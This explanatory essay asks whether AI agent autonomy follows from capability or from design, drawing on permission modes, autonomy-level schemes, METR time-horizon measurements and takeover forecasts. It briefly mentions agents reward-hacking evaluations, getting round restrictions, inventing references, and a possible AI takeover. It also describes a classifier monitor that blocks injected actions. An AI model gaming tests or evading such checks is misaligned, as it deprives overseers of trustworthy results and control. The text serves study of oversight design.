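# Does AI agent autonomy follow from capability, or from how agents are deployed?

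## What autonomy means and what is in dispute

An AI agent is a system built around an AI model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, to take actions towards a goal. Its autonomy is the extent to which it operates without human involvement. Companies give agents more to do unsupervised each year, and people disagree about why. Some forecasters treat this as the direct result of growing capability. Capability is what an agent can do when someone lets it try, and researchers usually measure it on test tasks. Others hold that people decide how autonomous an agent is, through software design, organisational habits and the law. Still others think that people could decide, but that competition leaves them little choice.

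The autonomy of Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can change while its capability stays the same. According to *permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, Manual mode makes the agent ask for consent before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. If a programmer asks it to find out why a test fails and repair the code, it needs approval to change the file, again to run the test, and again if it has to download something. In auto mode, the same model can take the same steps unattended. A second model, called a classifier, reviews actions before they run and blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text that the agent has read. The programmer can switch modes during a session by pressing Shift+Tab.

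That keypress doesn't make the model better at fixing code. It does slightly change how the agent behaves as well as what it may do, because auto mode also encourages the agent to continue without asking clarifying questions. A company can also change the setting for many people at once. Anthropic announced in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that new sessions on the main subscription plans would start in auto mode from August 14. A programmer who had never changed the setting then had a more autonomous agent than the day before, running on the same model.

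### The parts of an agent

Such an agent is built around a large language model, which produces the plans and the requests for action. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes a loop around the model: plan how to make progress, act with the available tools, observe the outcome, and repeat. The software that runs the loop is the harness. It turns the model's output into actions and the results back into input, and it can contain checkpoints where the agent has to wait for approval. The study uses a separate term, scaffold, for the software that supplies tools and memory, though in looser usage "harness" covers both.

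Permissions are the rules, enforced by the harness, about which actions need consent and which the agent may not take. The user is whoever makes the request. An AI company trains the model, a product developer (often the same company) writes the harness, and the user picks a mode, though an employer can limit that choice. In Claude Code, for example, administrators can switch off auto mode for a whole organisation.

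Permissions come in two kinds. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, such as which folders it can write to, and an approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that users can combine these in different ways. One combination lets Codex only read files but never requires it to ask. Another lets it edit files freely but requires it to ask before running any command outside a trusted set.

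*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) draws the same distinction more generally, separating agency from autonomy. Agency is the capacity to form an intention (loosely, any impetus for action) and carry it out, so it depends heavily on tools. An agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day in the background of an application, doing sums in bulk with no user watching. An agent that has many tools but keeps going back to its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy. Codex in its read-only setting with the prompts turned off is much like the calculator agent.

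Granted autonomy also needs to be distinguished from exercised autonomy. Granted autonomy is how much developers, users, organisations or the law permit an agent to do without asking. Exercised autonomy is how much the agent does without human involvement in a given deployment. If Claude Code in auto mode stops after two minutes to ask which of two repairs the programmer prefers, it has exercised less autonomy than it was granted. An agent that gets round a restriction has exercised more than it was granted.

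Independent judgment differs from both of these. It means deciding what is worth doing, or whether work is good, when there is no quick and clear check. Repairing a failed test is a verifiable task, since anyone can rerun the test and quickly see whether the repair worked. An agent could repair tests for a week without a human and never have to judge whether the program was worth writing. Reid and colleagues regard software engineering as something of an exception because its work can be checked in this way. They write that agents struggle most in fields such as law, where checking the work takes a qualified practitioner, and in long-range planning, where nobody has a correct answer to compare a plan with.

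### Three definitions of autonomy

Researchers do not use "agent" or "autonomy" consistently. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of "agent". OpenAI's definition stresses that the system accomplishes tasks independently, while Anthropic's stresses that the model directs its own process and use of tools. The problem is worse for "autonomy", because the choice of definition can settle whether autonomy follows from capability or deployment before anyone has looked at the evidence.

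Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and they grade it in five levels by the user's role, from operator to observer. They contrast this with the idea that autonomy inevitably rises with capability. A developer can use the same model, tools and environment to build an agent that consults its user before every step or one that never does. If autonomy is defined as a feature of design, then design determines it, and no discovery about future models could show otherwise. It remains open which level developers will choose once their agents improve, and Feng and colleagues grant that capability can influence autonomy.

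Capability also matters in their proposed method for measuring autonomy. Testers first run an agent on a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success rate, they run it again with a user who approves actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until it passes. The least help it needs to pass determines its level. An agent built to wait for approval would presumably stall in the first run, so design still affects the result. But a stronger model in the same harness may reach a higher level without any redesign.

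A group mostly at Carnegie Mellon University starts from the other end. Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, gathered records of agents attempting test tasks and broke the records down into steps. The number of steps at the finest grain gives the complexity of a task, k. If SR(k) is the share of tasks of complexity k that an agent completes, and H is the success rate that somebody requires, then

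Autonomy = max { k : SR(k) ≥ H }

or in words, the most complex class of task that the agent completes from end to end at the required rate. Take an imaginary agent that completes 95% of two-step tasks, 85% of four-step tasks and 60% of six-step tasks, and suppose these are the only kinds. For a user who requires 80%, its autonomy is four. For one content with 50%, it is six.

Wang and colleagues call this a capability boundary, and under this definition the capability view is almost certain to hold. A better model completes harder tasks and therefore has more autonomy, whatever anyone permits it to do. Switching Claude Code from Manual to auto mode would change the permitted actions but not the boundary. They offer the number to help users decide what to delegate, not as the basis for a forecast. If an agent falls below the required rate on a whole task, the user can break the task into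 pieces that the agent does reliably. They also found some evidence, on the few coding tests that allow a fair comparison, that agents did better in one harness (OpenHands) than in another (SWE-agent). So even capability, measured this way, is a property of the whole agent and not of the model alone.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's products, instead treats autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment. The model shapes it by stopping to ask when uncertain, the user by choosing how closely to watch, and the product by its design. This definition has the merit of not settling the dispute in advance, but it makes autonomy harder to measure. One of the study's main proxies is how long Claude Code works before it stops, so a faster model that finishes the same job sooner appears less autonomous by that measure.

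Anthropic infers from its usage records what it calls a deployment overhang, a gap between the autonomy that models can handle and the autonomy they exercise in practice. The idea depends on distinguishing capability from exercised autonomy, because defining autonomy as the limit of a model's capability leaves no such gap.

### More than one scale

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) gives another reason to doubt that agents fall on a single scale from less to more autonomous. It describes agents along four dimensions, each graded from 0 to 5, and grades four systems. It defines autonomy as the capacity to act without external direction or control. Efficacy is the power to affect the surroundings, which depends on how much an agent can change and how much the setting matters. Simulations count least, the physical world counts most, and influence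 through human intermediaries falls in between. Goal complexity ranges from pursuing a single aim directly, through balancing and ordering many subgoals, to generating new goals independently. Generality is the range of tasks an agent can handle.

| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
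| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (with tools) | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo (driverless car) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same grade for autonomy but different grades in every other column. The Waymo car ranks highest on autonomy and efficacy but below a plain chatbot on generality. The grades are the two researchers' judgments, not measurements, and the language models among the four systems are long out of date. But the order changes so much between columns that raising or lowering one grade would not make it the same in all of them.

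Defenders of the capability view can fairly reply that AlphaGo and the Waymo car are specialised machines, and that the dimensions may well rise together among general-purpose agents built on language models. From ChatGPT-3.5 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, three of the four grades go up and none goes down. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel expect better reasoning to raise autonomy and goal complexity together. But they also stress that new tools or a new deployment can change an agent's profile while the underlying model stays the same. The step from a chat-only system to one with tools is partly a change of this kind.

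Auto mode also looks different under their definition of autonomy. External control can come from another AI system, so the classifier that stands in for the programmer counts as control. By this definition, the agent has gained less autonomy than the programmer's absence suggests, though it has gained a good deal if autonomy is measured by human involvement alone.

### What "linear" means, and where the views part

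In this dispute, calling the growth of autonomy "linear" means that agents move along a single path, in one direction, because their capability grows. The word doesn't refer to a straight line on a graph, and forecasters who expect capability to lead to full autonomy mostly claim exponential growth. Their usual evidence is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human expert working time, at which a fitted curve predicts that an agent will succeed at a stated rate, such as 50%. Reid and colleagues reproduce a time-horizon chart by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, to illustrate how rapidly agents have improved since late 2024, mainly at software tasks. Even if capability grows exponentially, the growth of autonomy is linear in this sense if it follows capability. It would count against the linear view if equally capable agents kept very different degrees of autonomy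 for years, or if people took autonomy back while capability kept growing.

The capability view is that autonomy follows from what agents can do, so better models will have more of it until they exercise independent judgment. The design view is that developers choose how autonomous an agent is, at any level of capability. The institutional view is that organisations, professions and laws determine how quickly agents become autonomous, because diffusion, the spread of a technology through society, is slow and depends on them. The competition view is that autonomy is a choice in principle, but firms and states that keep humans involved fall behind rivals that do not.

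The August change to Claude Code offers some support for each view. Auto mode does not support some older models, which fits the capability view, and it is a setting that a company chose to change, which fits the design view. In organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, sessions still start in Manual mode unless someone chooses otherwise. OpenAI offers a reviewing agent for Codex that can also stand in for the user. This similarity fits the competition view, but it does not by itself prove that either company felt forced.

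The views differ more on four questions of fact. The first is whether success at longer tasks brings independent judgment, or only longer stretches of work that someone can check. The second is how much autonomy people actually give to agents that could handle more. The third is whether aircraft, remote-controlled robots and driverless cars gained autonomy as their capability grew. The fourth is whether limits on autonomy hold when competitors loosen theirs, when an agent finds a way round them, or when people pay less attention because they have to approve many actions, nearly all of them harmless (approval fatigue).

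## The view that autonomy follows from capability

The argument that autonomy follows from capability has three premises:

1. The length of task that AI agents can finish grows steadily.
2. An agent that can finish longer tasks needs less human help.
3. People hand over work once an agent no longer needs help with it.

If all three hold, agents exercise more autonomy as they become more capable. In a stronger version of this view, choosing what to work on is another skill agents will acquire, so they will eventually direct their own work.

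The best-known forecasters make only part of this argument or attach conditions to it. METR measures the length of tasks that AI agents can complete and has found no sign of the growth slowing, but it warns against several conclusions that people draw from its chart. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster now at METR, expects the growth to continue. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she also argues, with stated doubts, that teams of agents may soon manage long projects themselves. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed scenario of the next few years, comes closest to the whole argument, but it has two endings, and AI development slows down in one of them. Its forecast is therefore that people will hand over control unless they decide not to, which is weaker than claiming that autonomy must follow capability.

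### How METR measures the length of tasks

METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports results for each model on tasks that come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can score the result.

METR first finds out how long each task takes a person. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the task as quickly as they can, given the same instructions as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which is two hours for attempts of one hour and four hours. When this doesn't work, for example because too few people succeed, METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at Berkeley, put the share of such tasks at 29% in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

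Next, METR connects a model to a harness and runs the resulting agent six times on each task. A program marks each run as a success or a failure. Reviewers then check suspicious runs for reward hacks, in which an agent gets a passing score without doing the work.

Finally METR fits a logistic curve to each agent's results. The curve falls smoothly from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If p is the chance of success and t is the time the task takes a human, then

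log( p / (1 − p) ) = α − β log₂ t

The fraction p / (1 − p) is the odds of success. A more capable agent has a higher α, and the slope β determines how fast the odds fall as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the odds are even, and the 80% horizon is the length at which they are four to one.

A hypothetical agent might have a 50% horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Each time the task length halves, the odds of success multiply by e^0.6, or about 1.8. A 1-hour task is two halvings below 4 hours, so the odds are about 3.3 to 1 and the agent succeeds about 77% of the time. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, which take about 2.3 halvings (ln 4 divided by 0.6). A user who wants that success rate would need to keep tasks to about 48 minutes or less, even though the agent's 50% horizon is 4 hours.

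### The trend, and forecasts based on it

METR's researchers introduced the measure in March 2025. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models, at around 50 minutes. The best agents' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A revised version of the paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), gave around 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The paper predicted that, if the results carried over to real software work, AI systems would within five years be able to automate many software tasks that take people a month.

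Later estimates show faster growth. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* expanded the task set from 170 to 228. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but it was 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Part of the speed-up came from the change of tasks, which lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised them for several newer models. But growth also sped up on the old tasks, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024. The new set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them.

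By May 2026 METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with these tasks. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added that those capabilities were also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gave the new figures, citing the news outlet The Information. The best agents, including one running OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks agents could finish was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That is about tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold at the original rate of one doubling every seven months.

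The faster pace may not last. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argued that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, can't keep increasing its share of spending on computing power as quickly once that share is large. The figure reported in November doesn't show a slowdown yet. The growth may also be narrower than it looks on the chart. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration on three of the measures of AI progress it examined, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers. It cautioned that progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

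On the kind of task METR uses, though, progress has been faster than at least one careful forecaster expected. On January 14, 2026, Cotra predicted the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year. The record then was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by December. She allowed for faster growth, with a median forecast of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of around 40. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In March, Cotra wrote that her forecast already felt "much too conservative" and raised her guess to over 100 hours.

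No agent had passed 24 hours by then, and the 12-hour figure was very rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra relied more on the individual results. Opus 4.6 had at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks in the set that would take people more than eight hours, and ten months remained. The working week reported in November is about 40 hours, well above her January median but below her March guess.

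Kokotajlo's group made the opposite mistake, at least at first. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's first year with what happened and found that progress on quantitative measures had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026.

### Two statistical checks

Two reanalyses of METR's data appeared in the autumn of 2026. Both bear on the premise that task length grows steadily.

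METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian dropped this assumption and estimated the relation from the results of 26 AI models on METR's 228 tasks. Difficulty rises fairly evenly over most of the range but is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a half-hour task is hardly harder for an AI model than a two-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

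Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. The flat stretch mainly distorts estimates for older models such as GPT-4, which has a horizon of about 4 minutes, and today's agents are far past that stretch. The problem for forecasts is that difficulty may not rise with length in the same way for longer tasks. The 228 tasks in this analysis only go up to about 30 hours, though Faisal reports that METR's November update added much longer ones. If difficulty rises steeply somewhere between a week and a year, horizons will appear to stall while models keep improving. Another flat stretch would make horizons jump with little real improvement.

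*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the second reanalysis, by the pseudonymous LessWrong author ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how errors in the human times would affect the results. It accounted for failed human attempts, averages based on only a few people, and tasks that no person completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves were much less robust. Counting the failed attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

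A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so at 3.6 months per doubling, an error that large would change the date at which agents reach a given task length by only about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR happened to give its harder tasks to its strongest people. If it did, those tasks would look shorter than they really are, and the doubling time could also be wrong.

So the growth on METR's tasks holds up well, but it is less clear how far it extends to other work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that horizons on other work are far shorter.

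### Whether longer tasks mean less help

There is good reason to expect agents with longer horizons to need less help. When METR announced *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, it observed that agents often seemed to have the skills for each step but failed to string many steps together. A supervisor can make up for this weakness by noticing mistakes and putting the agent back on course. The paper attributes the growth in horizons primarily to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. If that is right, agents have been learning to do part of what their supervisors did.

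But METR says that a time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously. The horizon measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. Agents are typically several times faster than people at the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person two hours may take an agent a fraction of that. By METR's reckoning, an agent that solves a thousand one-hour mathematics problems in a row has done a one-hour task a thousand times, not a thousand-hour task, even if nobody checks on it for days. An agent can therefore have a modest horizon and still exercise a great deal of autonomy, or the reverse.

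METR's tasks also leave out much of what people need help with at work. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or a freelancer could do in two hours, and someone who already knows the project could do more in that time. Most jobs involve dealing with other people and have no automatic test of success. For these reasons METR denies that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs.

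Reliability also matters, because a user whose agent fails half the time, on tasks where failure has serious consequences, has to check everything it does. For the imaginary agent with a 4-hour horizon, the same formula gives a 99% horizon of about 70 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, to measure them accurately, but it expects them to show a similar trend. A defender of the capability view can therefore reply that users who need high reliability will still hand work over, but later. If the slope of the imaginary agent's curve stayed the same, its 99% horizon would reach 4 hours after 7.7 more doublings, which would take a little over two years at the rate reported in November.

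Users can accept a less reliable agent if they can easily check its results, because they can let it try several times and keep an attempt that passes. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, at least one of three would succeed 87.5% of the time. In practice, repeated attempts help less than this, because an agent tends to get the same result each time it tries a given task. Nguyen and Fithian found that every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, which were close to its time horizon. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

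This gives some support to the premise that people hand over work once an agent can do it without help. Someone who learns which kinds of job an agent always gets right can stop supervising those jobs long before the agent is reliable in general, so the agent's autonomy would grow one kind of job at a time.

### From finishing tasks to directing work

*AI 2027* turns the trend into a scenario about autonomy, in which a fictional AI company's agents take over its programming and then its research. The research produces better agents, which speed up further research, and the company goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, during 2027. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for AI to match people in all areas, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

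They have now moved back towards that date. The main reason is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times would be unsurprising, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold, five months ahead of the scenario. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also says that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

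Lifland and colleagues now all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, assuming that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also see a 35 to 65% chance of AI that could automate all white-collar work before 2028. They regard these forecasts as a reason to pause or slow AI development, as does the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*. Neither he nor Lifland's group treats the outcome as inevitable.

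Lifland and colleagues define the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than employ the best human researchers in the world with no AI. But a real company could have both. It might prefer AI researchers to human ones and still want people to choose the projects and check the results, so the milestone could arrive without the company handing over control of its research. To conclude that companies would hand over control, the forecast needs a further reason why they would give up supervision, such as pressure from competitors.

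The forecast also assumes that judgment improves along with everything else. One of its methods extrapolates "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments are worth running, which is close to independent judgment. This method gives July or September 2027. After the group fitted its main model to METR's estimate, AI in the model typically had the taste of a median human researcher by September 2026. The model implies this, but it is not a test result. Other methods don't use research taste. Extrapolating from how much Anthropic says it has automated its research gives late 2027, and extrapolating from how much staff say AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028.

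Cotra describes another way agents might come to run whole projects, which would demand less of them. One person can debug a failed test in an hour, but five people can't usefully share the job, because each step depends on the one before. A month of software work is easier to divide, and people always split a project of several years into smaller parts. If all long projects can be divided like this, agents that consistently manage 80-hour tasks could keep a project of any size going. Some would spend their working week dividing up the current goal and others would carry out the parts, with written records so that no agent had to remember the whole project.

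Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work. Teams benefit when everyone understands the wider project, and dividing a six-month project precisely enough that nobody needs that understanding might take two months. Still, she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, because agents are cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do. If the trend holds, the two-month task would not be much of an obstacle. Two months is about 330 working hours, or about two doublings beyond 80 hours, which would take a little over seven months at the latest reported rate. However, the manager agents in her example start from a goal, and she does not suggest that they would choose it.

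## The view that developers choose how autonomous an agent is

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can decide how autonomous an agent is separately from how capable it is. Even a weak agent can do a simple, narrow job alone. Forecasts in which agents take over whole projects assume that people will hand over work once agents can do it unaided, but on this view developers don't have to build agents that way.

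### One agent at five levels

To explain their five levels, Feng and colleagues imagine an agent whose user wants to know how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent's model can operate a computer through the screen, as a person would, and its tools let it browse the web, run code and write documents. The agent and the user share a computer. The task, model, tools and shared computer stay the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

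| Level and user's role | Who plans | Can the user take over? | What the agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The user never gives up control | Consent to anything the user did not request |
| 2. Collaborator | Both | Yes, at any time | What to do when something blocks it |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Not directly, but the user can pause it and request changes | Preferences, expert knowledge and comments on the plan |
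| 4. Approver | The agent | Only by refusing what it asks for | Passwords, and consent to consequential actions |
| 5. Observer | The agent | No, but there is an emergency off-switch | Nothing |

A user acting as an operator does the research with the agent's help. The user decides to start with published reports and turn to data later. The agent suggests search terms, summarises a report when the user presses a button, and completes lines of code while the user analyses the data.

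When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly, perhaps leaving the agent to read reports but doing the data analysis themselves. When a paywall blocks an article, the agent tells the user, who decides to skip it. If the agent starts inventing references, the user can take over its part of the job.

A user acting as a consultant gives advice but no longer shares the work. The user can't edit the plan, but can tell the agent to hold off on data analysis until they have seen the research questions, and the agent then drops that step. The agent also asks the user which topics to explore further and whether its sources are reliable.

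A user in the approver role hears from the agent much less. The agent picks its own datasets and interrupts only for problems such as an analysis tool that requires an access key. If the user doesn't have a key, the agent changes the analysis. Before writing the report, it asks the user to confirm that the format should be a casual document with bullet points, whereas at the consultant level it might have asked what the user wanted from the report.

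An observer receives the finished report, with code and figures. They can read a log of the agent's activity but can't steer the agent. When something blocks the agent, it keeps trying or tries another approach.

Feng and colleagues don't regard the higher levels as better. They recommend the operator level for expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and the collaborator level for users who want to learn, such as a language student who would gain little from a full translation. The approver level suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They think the risks of the observer level may outweigh its benefits in most cases, but it could make sense for an agent confined to a simulation, or for a job so complex that user intervention would worsen the result.

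The five versions are only sketches. They show that developers can build agents with very different degrees of autonomy from the same parts, but not that all five would do the job well.

One scheme for measuring progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a broad range of tasks as well as people, grades systems by how well they perform and how general they are. It has a separate scale for autonomy, which runs from no AI, through AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator and expert, to AI as a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes higher levels possible, but people can still choose lower ones. A driving examiner, for example, would want a car without automation even if driverless cars were everywhere. The scheme separates autonomy from capability less sharply than Feng and colleagues do, because it also sets out how capable a system must be before each level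 becomes possible or likely.

### How developers set the level

A developer can begin by deciding what controls the order of the steps. Anthropic's *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* describes a fully autonomous agent as one in which the model decides which tools to use, in what order, and when to stop. In a workflow, the developer fixes the overall path and the model makes choices only within each step. A workflow version of the research agent might always search, summarise, wait for the user and then analyse data, even when a different order would work better.

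*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) describes other ways to set an agent's autonomy, with public authorities and other regulated organisations in mind. A checkpoint stops the agent at a fixed step every time, however good its output looks. With escalation, the agent decides when to stop, for example because its confidence has fallen below a threshold. A developer can also raise autonomy by giving a specialised second agent a subtask that a person used to do.

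Developers can also limit what an agent can do while nobody is watching. They can withhold a tool or restrict what it works on. A search tool might reach only one collection of documents, and a tool for updating records might reject changes to fields reserved for people. The tool enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model following instructions. Developers can also have the agent write a draft that a person later finalizes.

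Drafts help because mistakes in them are easy to reverse. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, not of whoever authorised it. A payment is just as hard to recover if a person approved it. So a developer who worries about an unsupervised action can sometimes make it easier to undo instead of adding an approval.

Limits on time and spending similarly restrict how much an agent can do before somebody checks on it. Willison, in *building effective agents*, quotes Anthropic's advice to include stopping conditions, such as a maximum number of iterations of the agent's loop. For spending, *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes separating permission to take part in an action from permission to take it independently. At one level, a purchasing agent could only propose payments, and even its proposals could be subject to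 a value limit. Two levels higher, it could pay without asking, within set bounds.

### Training agents to ask

Escalation works only if the agent recognises when it should stop. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, tested this ability on 300 programming and database tasks. In each task, people had removed or obscured three to five essential details, usually so that the agent would notice the problem only after starting work. The agent could ask a simulated colleague, who supplied a detail if the question was about it.

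Agents rarely asked the right questions. With complete information and three attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks. When it had to work out what information was missing and ask for it, it solved 39%, the best result of the four models. On the programming tasks, its success rate fell from 69% to 9%. These models date from early 2026, so newer ones may do better.

An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, but it would be a nuisance to work with. Trinh and colleagues therefore combine recall (R), the share of gaps that the agent asks about, with precision (P), the share of its questions that are relevant:

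Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An agent scores 14.5% if it covers 80% of the gaps but only 8% of its questions are useful. Training a smaller model to raise this score also helped it complete more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and database work.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, show in more detail how such training can work. They used questions about financial tables. Some were ambiguous, such as one about an amount that the table lists for both 2018 and 2019. Prompting a small model to choose between asking for clarification and answering didn't help much. The model asked about more of the clear questions (41%) than the ambiguous ones (33%).

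In training, the model gained 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous question and lost 0.3 for failing to. It also lost 0.3 for asking about a clear question, and got no bonus for leaving one alone. A further reward depended on how much the user's reply helped:

gain = log P(correct answer, given the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

A fixed copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.2 to 0.6, the gain is the natural logarithm of 3, or about 1.1. Li and colleagues multiply this by 0.3, so the question is worth about 0.33 points.

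After training, the model asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous questions and 26% of clear ones. It still asked too often, but a developer could presumably change how often it asks by adjusting the penalties. Better questions can also reduce how much help an agent needs. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask about underspecified programming tasks matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

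### Different levels for different actions

Developers can set all of these controls separately for each kind of action, so an agent's level often varies with what it is doing. Safin and Balta describe a system that sorts incoming documents for a public-sector organisation and emails them to the right department. It operates at the observer level when its confidence is high, because it sends the email without approval, and at the approver level otherwise, because a member of staff has to review the item. Another system they describe, which matches applicants to public funding, turns the criteria of funding programmes into rules without anyone approving each one, but asks applicants to check its summary of their project before it searches.

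Commercial products vary in the same way. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used the five levels to describe 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Within a single chatbot, ordinary conversation was at level 1 and a "deep research" mode was at levels 3 to 5. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent ranged from level 2 to level 4 and needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Users may not realise which requests will lead to actions with real consequences.

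*Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends certifying agents separately for each task for this reason. An agent permitted to compare products should not automatically be permitted to buy one, and the standard should be stricter for actions that are irreversible or involve large sums of money.

### The argument against full autonomy

If developers can choose a level, they can also choose never to build the highest one, and Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that they should make that choice. The four researchers, at the AI company Hugging Face, also use five levels, but define them by how much of the program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels, the model chooses between paths, how to use tools, and which steps to take and whether to continue.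 At the highest level, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code "beyond predefined constraints".

This scale can rank an agent differently from the one based on the user's role. A coding agent that writes new programs but needs consent to run each one is near the top of this scale and near the bottom of the other. If it works in a sandbox, it presumably isn't fully autonomous by either definition.

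Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research on agents to assess how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including privacy, safety and accuracy. They conclude that the more control people give up, the more risks they face. Errors can build up over many steps, and an agent with access to a user's accounts can leak more information or spend more money. At the first four levels, developers still decide what code the agent can use, so they can block dangerous operations in advance. An agent that writes its own code may cause breaches that its developers did not foresee. They compare this risk with a false alarm in 1980, when American computers wrongly showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles approaching and people discovered the mistake by checking other warning systems.

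Supporters of full autonomy reply that AGI would be fully autonomous and could help with problems such as climate change and hunger. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over AGI too, and they see no clear benefit in giving up all control. However, their review finds that some benefits grow with autonomy, including efficiency and help for users. The review also analyzes possible harms without measuring how often they happen, so it supports caution about full autonomy better than it supports any particular limit below that.

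### Autonomy certificates

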